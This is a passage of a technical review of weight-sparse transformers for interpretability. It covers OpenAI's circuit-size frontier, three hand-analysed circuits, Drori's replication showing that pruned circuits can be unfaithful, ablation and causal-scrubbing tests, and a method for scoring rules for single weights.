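This matters for building useful sparse models because today's capable models depend on very large amounts of training text as well as size. If the pattern continues, longer training would offset some of the legibility gained from width. The paper limits this finding to its current training budget, so the pattern might change for much larger models, which have more to learn from additional text.

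Limiting the number of nonzero activations improves the trade-off between loss and circuit size only up to a point. Sparse weights also reduce the need for a strict limit, because they let a model have more nonzero activations before its features start to mix unrelated concepts.

In a study of activation sparsity rather than weight sparsity, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also found that width can make up for lost capability. It measured loss for 35 combinations of M, which sets the width of the MLP layers, and K, which sets how many neurons may be active. The results fit the formula

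loss = c × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

with an R² of 0.944, which means that the formula accounts for about 94% of the variation. Halving K raises the predicted loss by about 1%, and doubling M lowers it by about 2.6%. A model could therefore halve its number of active neurons and keep the same loss if its MLP layers became about 1.3 times as wide.

That is a favorable trade-off, but the exponents do not apply to zeroed weights, which restrict connections instead of activity. The formula also describes only loss, so we cannot use it to predict circuit size. It does support the general idea that extra width can compensate for sparsity.

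### How comparable the models are

Another chart of the frontier, which includes the activation-sparsity experiments, covers losses from about 0.9 to 1.6 nats and circuits from about 1,000 to 10,000 edges. Its settings may differ from those of the main chart, so we cannot combine the two into a longer trend.

The team lowered L0 more slowly for its largest and sparsest models, which may account for some of the difference between narrow and very wide models in the main chart. Using different schedules seems fair if the aim is to find the best model at each size, but it makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to width. The team tuned the learning rate separately for every experiment, so a poorly chosen rate is less likely to explain the narrower models' results.

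Gao and colleagues show which way the frontier moves over a roughly hundredfold range of total parameter counts. They fit no formula to it and give no rate at which circuits should shrink or loss should fall beyond that range. In November 2025 OpenAI took the chart as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable, but said it did not guarantee this for more capable systems.

### The limit at tens of millions of nonzero weights

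According to the paper's abstract, scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping models interpretable remains a challenge. The main chart doesn't show legibility breaking down at that limit, because it stops at 14.8 million nonzero weights. It shows only that allowing more nonzero weights at a fixed model size makes circuits larger. For comparison, GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, almost all of them nonzero.

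It is not clear whether the limit comes from the idea itself or from the current way of training. Gao and colleagues found that circuits in the existing models often spread a concept over several nodes that also do other things, especially in more complex tasks, though much less than dense models do. A small amount of superposition may be useful to a network, in which case some would remain at any size.

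The models may also still be too narrow. They have thousands of residual channels, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features, and the team suggests that a width closer to that might separate the remaining concepts. Going from 2,048 channels to 1 million with the same number of layers would multiply the number of weights, including zeros, by about 240,000. If that much width is necessary, it may be impossible to test the team's suggestion with the present method, even if it is right.

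Gao and colleagues also suggest combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, so the model could have more nonzero weights in total without using all of them on each token. They expect this might allow a higher L0 before the model starts computing in superposition.

No published work appears to have passed the limit by early December 2026. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version states the same limit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that larger models with sparse weights may offer a path to systems that are both capable and interpretable. They also describe preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved, and list unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

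Some of the later research examines existing small sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) tested one of the OpenAI models, with about 99% of its weights at zero, and a model of Drori's, with about 98% at zero. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead breaks the weights of trained dense models into sparse factors. That may make larger models easier to study, but it does not test whether a model trained with sparse weights stays legible as L0 grows.

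## Three circuits read by hand and how far they could be followed

A low edge count is useful only if someone can work out what the edges do. To test this, Gao and colleagues picked three of their 20 tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a researcher-day on each. They removed nodes that barely affected the task, described what the rest respond to, and checked the descriptions by swapping activations between examples. The resulting circuits are far smaller than those in the scaling experiments, which average hundreds or thousands of edges.

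The team also counted every edge that joins a circuit's parts to the rest of the model, whether or not the task uses it. Pruning needs examples of a task, so it can only find mechanisms someone already knows to look for. If a part has few edges in total, a reader could in principle follow all of them without a task in mind.

The string-closing circuit comes from the older 118-million-parameter model. OpenAI's guide to the released code lists the other two under a 475-million-parameter model.

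### Closing a string

Suppose the model has read `print("red apples` and has to predict the next token. The right answer is `")`, but if the string had opened with a single quote it would be `')`. The opening bracket and quote form one token, `("` or `('`, so the model has to find that token and copy its type. The circuit does this in four steps:

1. The embeddings put single quotes on one residual channel and double quotes on another.
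2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn these into two new signals. Channel 985, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of quote. Channel 460, the quote-type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 (this older model is deeper than most of the others) uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value.
4. The head writes the value to channel 83 at the last token, where a positive number favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

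The head's query is a positive constant, so the last token attends to tokens where the key is high. In an invented example, the match between query and key is 8 at `("` and 0 at the three other tokens. Attention is proportional to e raised to the match, so `("` gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 3), or 99.9% of the attention. If the classifier is +1 there, the head carries almost exactly +1 to the last token. A single quote would get the same attention, but its value would be −1.

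The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, all shown in the team's diagram. Six nodes are in the MLP layer (two reads, two neurons and two writes) and six are in the attention layer (two reads, a query, a key, a value and a write).

Gao and colleagues checked the constant query on the whole training distribution. Holding the query at that constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant therefore accounts for about four-fifths of what the query contributes, and the rest must come from variation that the circuit ignores.

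The head's output is also interpretable on ordinary training text, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers note that they cherry-picked this node and that others are less clean. The near-zero output outside strings also shows that the nine edges are not a full explanation, because on their own they would keep copying the quote type after the string closed. The full model must have some other way to turn the signal off.

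The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel to the rest of the network. Someone without task examples would have to work out which of the 41 belong together, but that is a manageable number, and the team is optimistic that it could be done.

### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to end a flat list such as `[5, 3, 11` with `]`, and a nested list such as `[[5, 3, 11` with `]]`. The circuit relies on the earlier opening brackets and does not use the embedding of the last token.

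The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels. A value channel in layer 2 sums them, so it is active at every opening bracket. Its attention head has a query close to zero and the same key everywhere, so it attends to all tokens equally and writes the average of the bracket signal to channel 1249, labeled "nesting depth".

A head in layer 4 then turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query and has a strong attention sink, a learned number that lets the head attend to nothing. If the sink's score is 10, a token that scores 5 in a flat list gets under 1% of the attention, but it gets over 99% if a nested list raises its score to 15. The head therefore writes to channel 1079 only in nested lists, which leads the model to predict `]]`.

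As drawn, the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the team had to simplify it by hand first. Attention layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, apparently amplifying what layer 2 wrote. The researchers removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. They did something similar with neurons in the last MLP layer. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they tested whether the parts were redundant.

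Replacing layer 3's output on this channel with a multiple of layer 2's raised the loss on general text by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. A similar replacement for the last MLP layer raised the loss by 0.000058 nats, compared with 0.000269 for deletion. Both replacements recover roughly 80% of the part's effect, which is good evidence that the parts are mostly redundant, though about a fifth of the effect remains unexplained.

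### Errors that the circuit predicts

Channel 1249 is called "nesting depth", but as described it measures something closer to how common opening brackets have been in the text so far. The circuit averages over all of that text and doesn't subtract a bracket once it has closed. Gao and colleagues used this behavior to predict two kinds of mistake.

An irrelevant bracket should raise the average. Adding a comment with an extra `[` on the line before a flat list made the model wrongly close the list with `]]`.

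Second, a long list should lower the average, because the same few brackets are spread over more tokens. The researchers call this context dilution. Attention can average but it can't add, and an average depends on length in a way that a sum does not. According to notes from a talk on the paper by Gao and colleagues, the attention sink partly solves this by acting like about 100 extra tokens. The signal is then roughly

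b / (n + s)

where b is the number of opening brackets, n is the number of tokens so far, and s is the number of tokens the sink is worth. While n is much smaller than s, the bottom of the fraction hardly changes, and the average behaves like a count.

The table compares a head without a sink to one with s = 100. For each, I set the cut-off for `]]` halfway between the flat and nested signals at 20 tokens, which gives 0.075 without the sink and 0.0125 with it.

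| Tokens so far | Flat, no sink | Nested, no sink | Flat, with sink | Nested, with sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.0071 | 0.0143 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |

Without a sink, the nested list falls below the cut-off after about 27 tokens. A sink delays this error until 60 tokens but can't prevent it.

The full, unpruned model fails in the same way. Gao and colleagues gave it nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the activation of channel 1249 shrank and the model became less likely to answer `]]`, until the wrong answer was more likely. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a good score after pruning, because a description based on the pruned circuit correctly predicted a new failure in the whole model.

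The same attack worked on dense models of similar ability, so the weakness is not specific to sparse training. The dense models may not average their brackets, though, because a different mechanism could produce the same error. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied dense models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters that make mistakes when balancing parentheses. It found that many attention heads and neurons make separate predictions, some reliable and some not, and that errors occur when the unreliable ones dominate. Long lists might also cause the unreliable ones to dominate. To settle the question, someone would have to find the averaging head in a dense model.

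### Tracking a variable's type

The third task is a version of the one in which the model has to tell a set from a string:

```
current = set()
for item in items:
    print(item)
current
```

The next token here should be `.add`, because `current` is a set. Information in a transformer only flows forward, so when the model processes `current` on the first line, it has not yet reached `set()` and can't store the type with the name. It has to store the name with the type instead.

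A head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies the embedding of `current` onto the `set()` token. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as both query and key. The last token therefore attends to the `set()` token, which now carries a matching name, and copies its type.

The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels, with 100 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues say they believe this is what happens, but they give only a rough diagram, not the weight-by-weight account they give for strings. OpenAI says its explanations of the more complicated behaviours are partial but still predict what the model does.

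The task also uses the same variable name every time. A circuit could solve it by recognizing the word `current`, so success doesn't show that the model can keep two variables apart. The team's list of 20 tasks includes a version with changing names, which would be a better test.

### How entangled the circuits are

| Circuit | Parts counted | Edges to the rest of the network | Could someone read it without task examples? |
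|---|---|---|---|
| String closing | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | The team is optimistic |
| Bracket counting | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from omitted parts | Probably difficult |
| Variable type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

The omitted parts of the bracket circuit are 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7. If they were included, a reader starting from scratch would have to search 1,500 edges to find an algorithm that a four-edge diagram can show. The string circuit's diagram has nine edges, but its parts are much easier to separate from the rest of the model. Circuit size therefore leaves out an important part of legibility, because it includes only the edges inside a circuit and not those leading out of it.

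Edge counts don't determine how completely a circuit can be explained either. The team explained the variable-type circuit less completely than the bracket circuit, even though it has about 14 outside edges per part, compared with 47 for the six bracket channels. Both circuits come from the same model, so a difference in training can't be the reason.

The explanations became less complete as the tasks became harder, even though all three tasks are trivial for a programmer. I would not put much weight on the exact pattern, because there are only three circuits and the cleanest one comes from a different model. The results also look better than they would for a typical task, because the team chose these three tasks for seeming simple. The circuits for the other 17 are probably harder to read.

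Reading a model without a task in mind has since had some success at a smaller scale. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, an automated search found reliable descriptions for about 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of the OpenAI models.

### Concepts that remain spread out

Ideally, each concept would have its own node and each node would have one function. The string circuit comes close. But in the bracket circuit, three residual channels encode the single fact that a token is `[`, and two attention layers write the depth. In the variable-type circuit, the second head uses three channels to match the name and two to copy the type.

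A reader can list the nodes when a concept is spread over only a few, so the spread is not a serious problem by itself. It becomes serious when the same nodes also have other functions, as they often do in the more complex tasks. A label that fits a node on the task examples can then be wrong on other text, and a change meant to affect one behaviour may affect several.

The researchers also examined randomly chosen nodes, excluding dead ones, and judged them "somewhat interpretable". They add that models this small are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. Nodes in a more capable model may therefore be harder to interpret.

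### Reading larger circuits

When Gao and colleagues announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, they wrote that many of the circuits would fit on a whiteboard. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale. He pointed out that the circuitry behind a model's goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

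The researchers hope for wider models, which might make each node easier to label, but a complex behaviour could still involve a huge number of nodes. They suggest automating the reading of circuits that large. They suspect that automated interpretability lacks good units to work with, and that sparse circuits could supply them.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models explain circuits. It used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the explanations could be checked against the right answers. One of the programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its circuit resembles the first half of the bracket counter, with one part that marks each "x" and an attention head that averages the marks.

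An agent received each circuit already isolated. For every component, it observed the activations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test it by intervening on the model. The best agent chose the right role from five categories for 79% of components; always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The best result for identifying the whole task was 83%. Written descriptions of the components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1 when the lower of two judges' marks was used.

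The agents built on stronger models usually started with sensible guesses and more often failed later, through incomplete tests, code that didn't run, or questions they left unresolved. This matters for sparse circuits because a plausible label is easy to produce, while checking took Gao and colleagues much of their day.

The benchmark is also easier in one respect, because its circuits average about two components, each a whole attention head or MLP layer, while a sparse circuit for a complex behaviour could have many thousands of much smaller parts. However, the agents ran on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and agents built on newer models may test their guesses more reliably. In a trial on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary dense model, the best agent correctly explained 8 of 10 components.

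If circuits are hard to understand only because they are large, more readers would help. Gao and colleagues also raise a more pessimistic possibility, that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. The bracket counter is readable because four edges and a short account of averaging explain most of what it does, including its mistakes. If a behaviour depends on thousands of small influences that can't be summarised, an automated reader could label every node correctly and still not produce an explanation that a person could use.

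## A replication on children's stories and a test of faithfulness

The OpenAI results all come from models of Python code, and one team designed the training, the tasks and the search for circuits. In February 2026, Jacob Drori of the Anthropic Fellows Program published *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an outside replication on English text. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than a dense one, but Drori also found that the pruned circuits can work quite differently from the full models.

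### Smaller circuits on two tasks out of three

Drori trained four two-layer models, each on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. The last column below is L0 divided by the share of nonzero weights.

| Width | Share of weights that are nonzero | L0 | Total parameter count, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense) | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million | 32 million |
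| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million | 260 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million | 450 million |

L0 rises and falls as the models get wider, so they allow a comparison between sparse and dense models but can't show how the frontier moves with scale. The training closely follows OpenAI's, except that L0 falls exponentially during training instead of linearly, which cuts it by the same proportion at each step and slightly improved the loss. Drori also trained each sparse model jointly with a dense one, for a purpose the study didn't end up pursuing, and expects that this made little difference.

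The pronoun task uses prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach, he", with ten common names, five male and five female. The second task simplifies the indirect-object test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small. In "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the model has to choose "her" over "him" to match the first name. In the third task, the model has to choose between a question mark and a full stop to end a sentence, as in "why do you want that key?" and "that is why I want the key."

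On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given task loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The choice of examples may have helped the dense model on that task, because Drori kept only sentences that the dense model already ended correctly with some confidence.

Drori counted nodes, so the advantage on the first two tasks can't come from the useless edges that inflate dense circuits in OpenAI's measure.

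The circuits also looked readable. In the question circuit, one attention head attends more to earlier words than to later ones. It carries a positive signal from words like "do" and "why" and a negative signal from pronouns. "Do you" therefore gives a positive total and "you do" a negative one, which is a reasonable way to detect a question. However, attention decreases only roughly with position, and Drori suspects this explanation is incomplete.

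### A circuit for a nonsense task

In earlier work on image recognition, researchers got good results from networks with random weights just by choosing which parts to switch off. This means choosing what to remove is a form of training, and pruning might build a mechanism that the full model doesn't have.

To test this, Drori changed the right answers in the pronoun task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Predicting children's stories does not require this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% for the "right" word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

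The search can choose among far more circuits than there are ways to sort the names. A two-layer model with 1,024 channels has about 22,500 nodes if it has four neurons per channel, and specifying a choice of 30 takes about 326 bits. Sorting ten names into two groups takes only 10 bits. The nonsense circuit probably also reused nodes that really do distinguish male names from female ones, connecting them to "is" and "when" by some accidental route.

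Drori found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes as the real one. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and someone who found one that size for a sensible task would be tempted to believe it.

### Nodes that work differently after pruning

The clearest mismatch is in an attention head that attends mainly to the name in the full model but evenly to every token in the pruned pronoun circuit. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head cannot weight some tokens more than others. The circuit still works because its only remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else, so an even average over the prompt carries mostly the name's gender. It uses the right source of information but omits the mechanism that directs the full model's attention to the name.

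Some nodes also changed what they respond to:

- In an indirect-object circuit, one node is negative on female names. In the full model it is positive on male names instead.
- Another node in an indirect-object circuit detects the gender of the first name and suppresses "him" when that name is female. In the full model, its activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name.
- A node in a question circuit distinguishes questions from statements. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.

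The first change is the mildest, because the node still appears to separate the genders in the same direction. The other two are more serious, since anyone who labelled these nodes from the circuit would be wrong about what they do in the model. This can happen because a node's activation is a sum over its inputs, and pruning removes most of those inputs. The remaining ones may form a clean signal that the removed inputs normally obscure.

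### The same loss from the wrong rule

Drori's fourth test used new prompts. In the indirect-object examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the first name, the correct rule, or by picking the gender opposite to the second name's. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

The full model, 3,072 channels wide, gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must mostly follow the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a task loss below 0.15 nats. Many of those circuits scored close to zero on same-gender prompts, because they had only the wrong rule.

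The wrong rule may have a small part in the full model too. Suppose each name adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the right pronoun (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other pronoun's). The second name then helps on opposite-gender prompts and hurts on same-gender ones. Treating the two averages as typical prompts gives

first name + second name = ln(0.89/0.11) ≈ 2.09

first name − second name = ln(0.81/0.19) ≈ 1.45

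The first name contributes about 1.8 and the second about 0.3. On this crude estimate, many pruning runs discarded the larger influence and kept the smaller one.

Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning examples would fix this case, but only because someone had already thought of the wrong rule. For a less familiar behaviour, a researcher may not know which alternative rules to exclude. The bracket-counting circuit did better on this kind of test, because researchers used it to predict correctly that the full OpenAI model would fail on long lists. So a pruned circuit can match the full model on new inputs, but a low task loss doesn't show that it will.

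### How normalization helps a small circuit

Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by its size. Drori suspected that this step, called layer normalization, artificially improves the performance of pruned circuits. Switching off most nodes shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining nodes have a larger effect on the scores.

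As a made-up example, suppose 40 nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours "she" over "he", and the stream's overall size is 20. The difference between the two scores is 40/20 = 2, so "she" gets 88% of the probability that the two words share. Pruning then keeps 4 of the 40 nodes, and the stream shrinks to a size of 2.

| | Nodes that favour "she" | Total they add | Divided by | Score difference | Probability of "she" |
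|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 40 | 40 | 20 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Circuit, normal division | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Circuit, full model's divisor | 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 | 55% |

With normal division, the circuit matches the full model using a tenth of the nodes, but the other 36 nodes supply nine-tenths of the full model's push toward "she".

Drori confirmed that the stream is smaller after pruning, and then froze the divisors by running the full model on each batch of text, saving the numbers it divided by, and using them in the pruned model. With the divisors frozen, the circuits were much larger at a given task loss. The same would happen in the example, where it would take all 40 nodes to bring the probability back to 88%.

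Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful, though. It led to circuits that did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori was surprised by this and suggested that one model may have had luckier search settings, since all 100 runs for a given model and task used the same tuned settings.

The OpenAI models also divide the stream by its size, so their circuits could benefit in the same way. OpenAI's pruning procedure also rescales a circuit's scores at the end, which can give the same boost. In the example, multiplying the frozen circuit's difference of 0.2 by 10 would restore it to 2. Ruling out this kind of amplification in the OpenAI circuits would require restricting both steps.

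### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Gao and colleagues set removed nodes to their average activation, but Drori mostly set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits in all but one comparison. A commenter on the post reported generally finding the opposite. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have produced more faithful circuits, while adding about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

The four tests are therefore weaker evidence about OpenAI's circuits than about Drori's. Nodes fixed at their averages still add something to the residual stream, which may keep its size closer to normal and limit the amplification. But mean ablation doesn't remove the underlying problem, because pruning still determines which nodes are fixed and which are left running.

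The pronoun circuit had about 10 nodes under one ablation method and about 100 under another. OpenAI's circuits for sparse and dense models probably differ at most fourfold in node count. The choice of ablation method can therefore affect circuit size more than the choice between a sparse and a dense model.

Earlier work on dense models found that circuit results depend on how components are ablated. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) set each removed component to the constant that gave the lowest expected loss, and found smaller circuits with lower loss than previous methods had. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways ablation experiments commonly differ, some of which change what the experiment measures. In the indirect-object task, a circuit found with zero ablation has to include everything the model needs to produce the right name. Replacing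 components with their average over similar prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name.

### What this does to the frontier

Pretraining loss is measured on the full model, so pruning can't distort that axis of the frontier, but it can distort circuit size. Circuits can shrink because a model does the task with fewer parts, or because the pruning search gets better at finding circuits that reach low task loss without reflecting how the model does the task. When Drori switched to zero ablation, the circuits shrank even though the models hadn't changed. Drori concludes that researchers should not aim only for smaller circuits and lower task loss, because that is likely to produce appealing but misleading explanations.

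The comparison between sparse and dense models would still hold if cheating shrank every model's circuits by the same proportion, but cheating may be easier in some models than in others. A wider model gives the search more nodes to choose from, though doubling the number of nodes adds only about one bit of choice for each node kept, so this effect may be small.

Researchers could prune every model on the frontier for a set of nonsense tasks as well as real ones. If the circuits for nonsense tasks shrank with width as quickly as those for real tasks, the smaller circuits in wide models would be poor evidence of simpler mechanisms.

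### Causal scrubbing

Before Drori's study, Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter check that Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*. The check swaps activations in every way that should be harmless if an explanation is correct.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then measuring how well the network still performs. Suppose the explanation is that one part of the network checks whether the first input is above 3, another checks whether the second is, and a third outputs whether either check succeeded. The first input is above 3 in both (5, 6) and (8, 0), so the first part's activation on one should work equally well on the other. Any part that the explanation leaves out should work with its activation from a random input.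 Causal scrubbing makes both kinds of swap throughout the network, working back from the output.

For the string-closing circuit, the first kind of swap would replace the quote-type signal at one `("` with the signal from a `("` in another program. The second would replace the activation of every node outside the circuit with that node's activation on unrelated code.

Redwood Research prefers real activations to zeros or averages because the claim under test is that a node carries no relevant information. Even if that claim is true, the model may need the node's activations to stay in their usual range. Real activations should also keep the residual stream near its normal size, which would remove much of the boost from normalization.

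The OpenAI circuits pass the first kind of swap test on some tasks but not all. In early experiments, the second kind alone was much harder to pass than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual states should usually hurt a circuit. This is plausible for a randomly chosen set of nodes, but pruning tries many sets and keeps the ones that do well, so it can find cases where unusual states help, even if they are rare.

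Drori thinks causal scrubbing may be too strict and tried a simpler test of whether a circuit contains the 20 nodes whose individual removal most increases the task loss. Every circuit Drori examined did poorly. Many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning, so they may just keep other activations in their normal range. Drori therefore doubts that this is the right test either.

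### Removing nodes in the worst possible combination

Another commenter, who works on splitting a model's weights into interpretable parts, had seen similar problems and suggested a different remedy. Ordinary pruning switches off everything outside the circuit at once, so it can drop important nodes whose effects cancel, such as one that adds 3 to a score and another that subtracts 3.

The remedy is to remove only some of the nodes outside the circuit, either chosen at random or selected by an optimizer, called the adversary, that searches for the combination that does the most damage. In the example, the adversary would remove the node that adds 3 and leave the one that subtracts 3. To pass this test, the circuit would have to include both nodes. According to the commenter, this also removes the need to freeze the divisors.

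Causal scrubbing could miss this kind of cancellation. By default, it replaces all of a node's unimportant inputs with their values on the same random text. If two of them cancel on every text, they will still cancel after the swap.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, showed how much an adversary can change the result. They split the weight matrices of a dense model with four layers and 67 million parameters into thousands of simple parts. After "The princess lost", the full model gave "her" a probability of 59%. Pruning without an adversary found a circuit of 6 parts that raised this to 90%, but when an adversary chose which other parts to remove, the probability fell below 0.05%.

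Pruning against random removals gave a circuit of 14 parts, which failed just as badly. Pruning against both random and adversarial removals gave a circuit of 150 parts, but even this one is evidently incomplete, since the probability of "her" under attack was 44%.

The 6-part circuit was more incomplete than wrong. Its parts match the two strongest pathways in the 150-part circuit almost exactly. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The small circuit also gave the right answer when "lady" replaced "princess". But it left out the parts that suppress competing predictions, which may be why it was more confident than the full model.

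An adversary can also be too strong. With enough optimization, it can combine tiny, irrelevant effects into a large error and break a circuit that most people would accept. The commenter's group limits this by making the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying way to decide how much robustness to require. Circuit size would therefore depend on the adversary's strength, and a fair comparison of sparse and dense models would have to use the same adversary for both.

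### Later comparisons of sparse and dense models

Drori criticizes the pruning algorithm and says the post's results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* later used one of Drori's models to study single weights. As a next step, Drori proposed choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

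Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse models to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared the ten most-used attention heads in the circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one. A high overlap would suggest that the models solve the task in similar ways, but many heads had tied scores, so the result depended on how the ties were broken. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.67 when the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, and 0.03 when the researchers broke them at random.

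Another of their results is more encouraging, because it shows that some nodes matter specifically for combining steps. In the 75% sparse model, they removed the nodes that appear in the circuits for compound proofs but not in those for the simpler component proofs. Accuracy on compound proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed above 99%.

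*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared circuit sizes under two kinds of ablation, but in image models that were trained densely and then made sparse. Under mean ablation, circuits took up a larger share of the network's nodes in the sparse models than in the dense one, by 0.7 percentage points at 70% sparsity and 1.5 points at 90%. Under a stricter test, which used real activations from other images, the difference was 1.1 points at 70% sparsity and 0.2 points at 90%, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. The 70% sparse model therefore looked simpler than the 90% one under mean ablation, but not under the stricter test.

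*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* reports less favourable results than OpenAI's on whether circuits are necessary in language models trained to be sparse. The sparse model it uses for comparison has 12 layers and about 27 million nonzero weights. On two of four tasks, including indirect objects, removing the pruned circuit barely hurt performance or even slightly improved it, so the circuit was not necessary. However, only about 68% of that model's weights are zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the result may reflect how dense the model still is.

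## Testing the meaning of single weights in sparse and dense models

Circuit sizes depend on which tasks researchers choose and on a pruning search that can misrepresent the full model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim avoided both problems by checking, one weight at a time, whether a short rule could predict where in ordinary text that weight matters. Their test is also relevant to Gao and colleagues' hope that people could someday read a sparse model without task examples to guide them.

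### Writing a rule for one weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran the model on the same text with and without a single MLP weight set to zero. At each token they measured how much the predictions changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They collected the tokens with the largest changes, enough to make up 90% of the total change, along with the eight tokens on either side of each.

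The researchers then gave these passages to a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote a short Python function that returns true or false for each token. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the function returns true if the token is `import` or `from`. They generated 100 candidate functions for each weight and kept the one with the best score.

To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere, restored it only at the tokens where the rule holds, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They also did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule does not hold:

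recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) / (L_off − L)

inverse = 1 − (L_else − L) / (L_off − L)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

L is the model's normal loss, and L_off is its loss without the weight. L_rule is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule holds, and L_else is the loss with it restored only where the rule does not hold. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all tokens (the coverage cap).

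Suppose that removing a weight increases the total loss by 400 nats over a million tokens of code, mostly at `for` and `while`.

| The rule holds if the token | Coverage | Extra loss, restored only there | Extra loss, restored only elsewhere | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is `for` or `while` | 1% | 60 | 360 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| is `for` | 0.7% | 160 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
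| contains a letter | 70% | 8 | 392 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| wins a coin toss | 50% | 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the `for` or `while` rule passes. The rule about letters scores higher but exceeds the coverage cap. Without the cap, a rule that is always true would get a perfect score even though it doesn't explain the weight. The cap also keeps a random rule's expected score at or below 0.5.

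### What the score can miss

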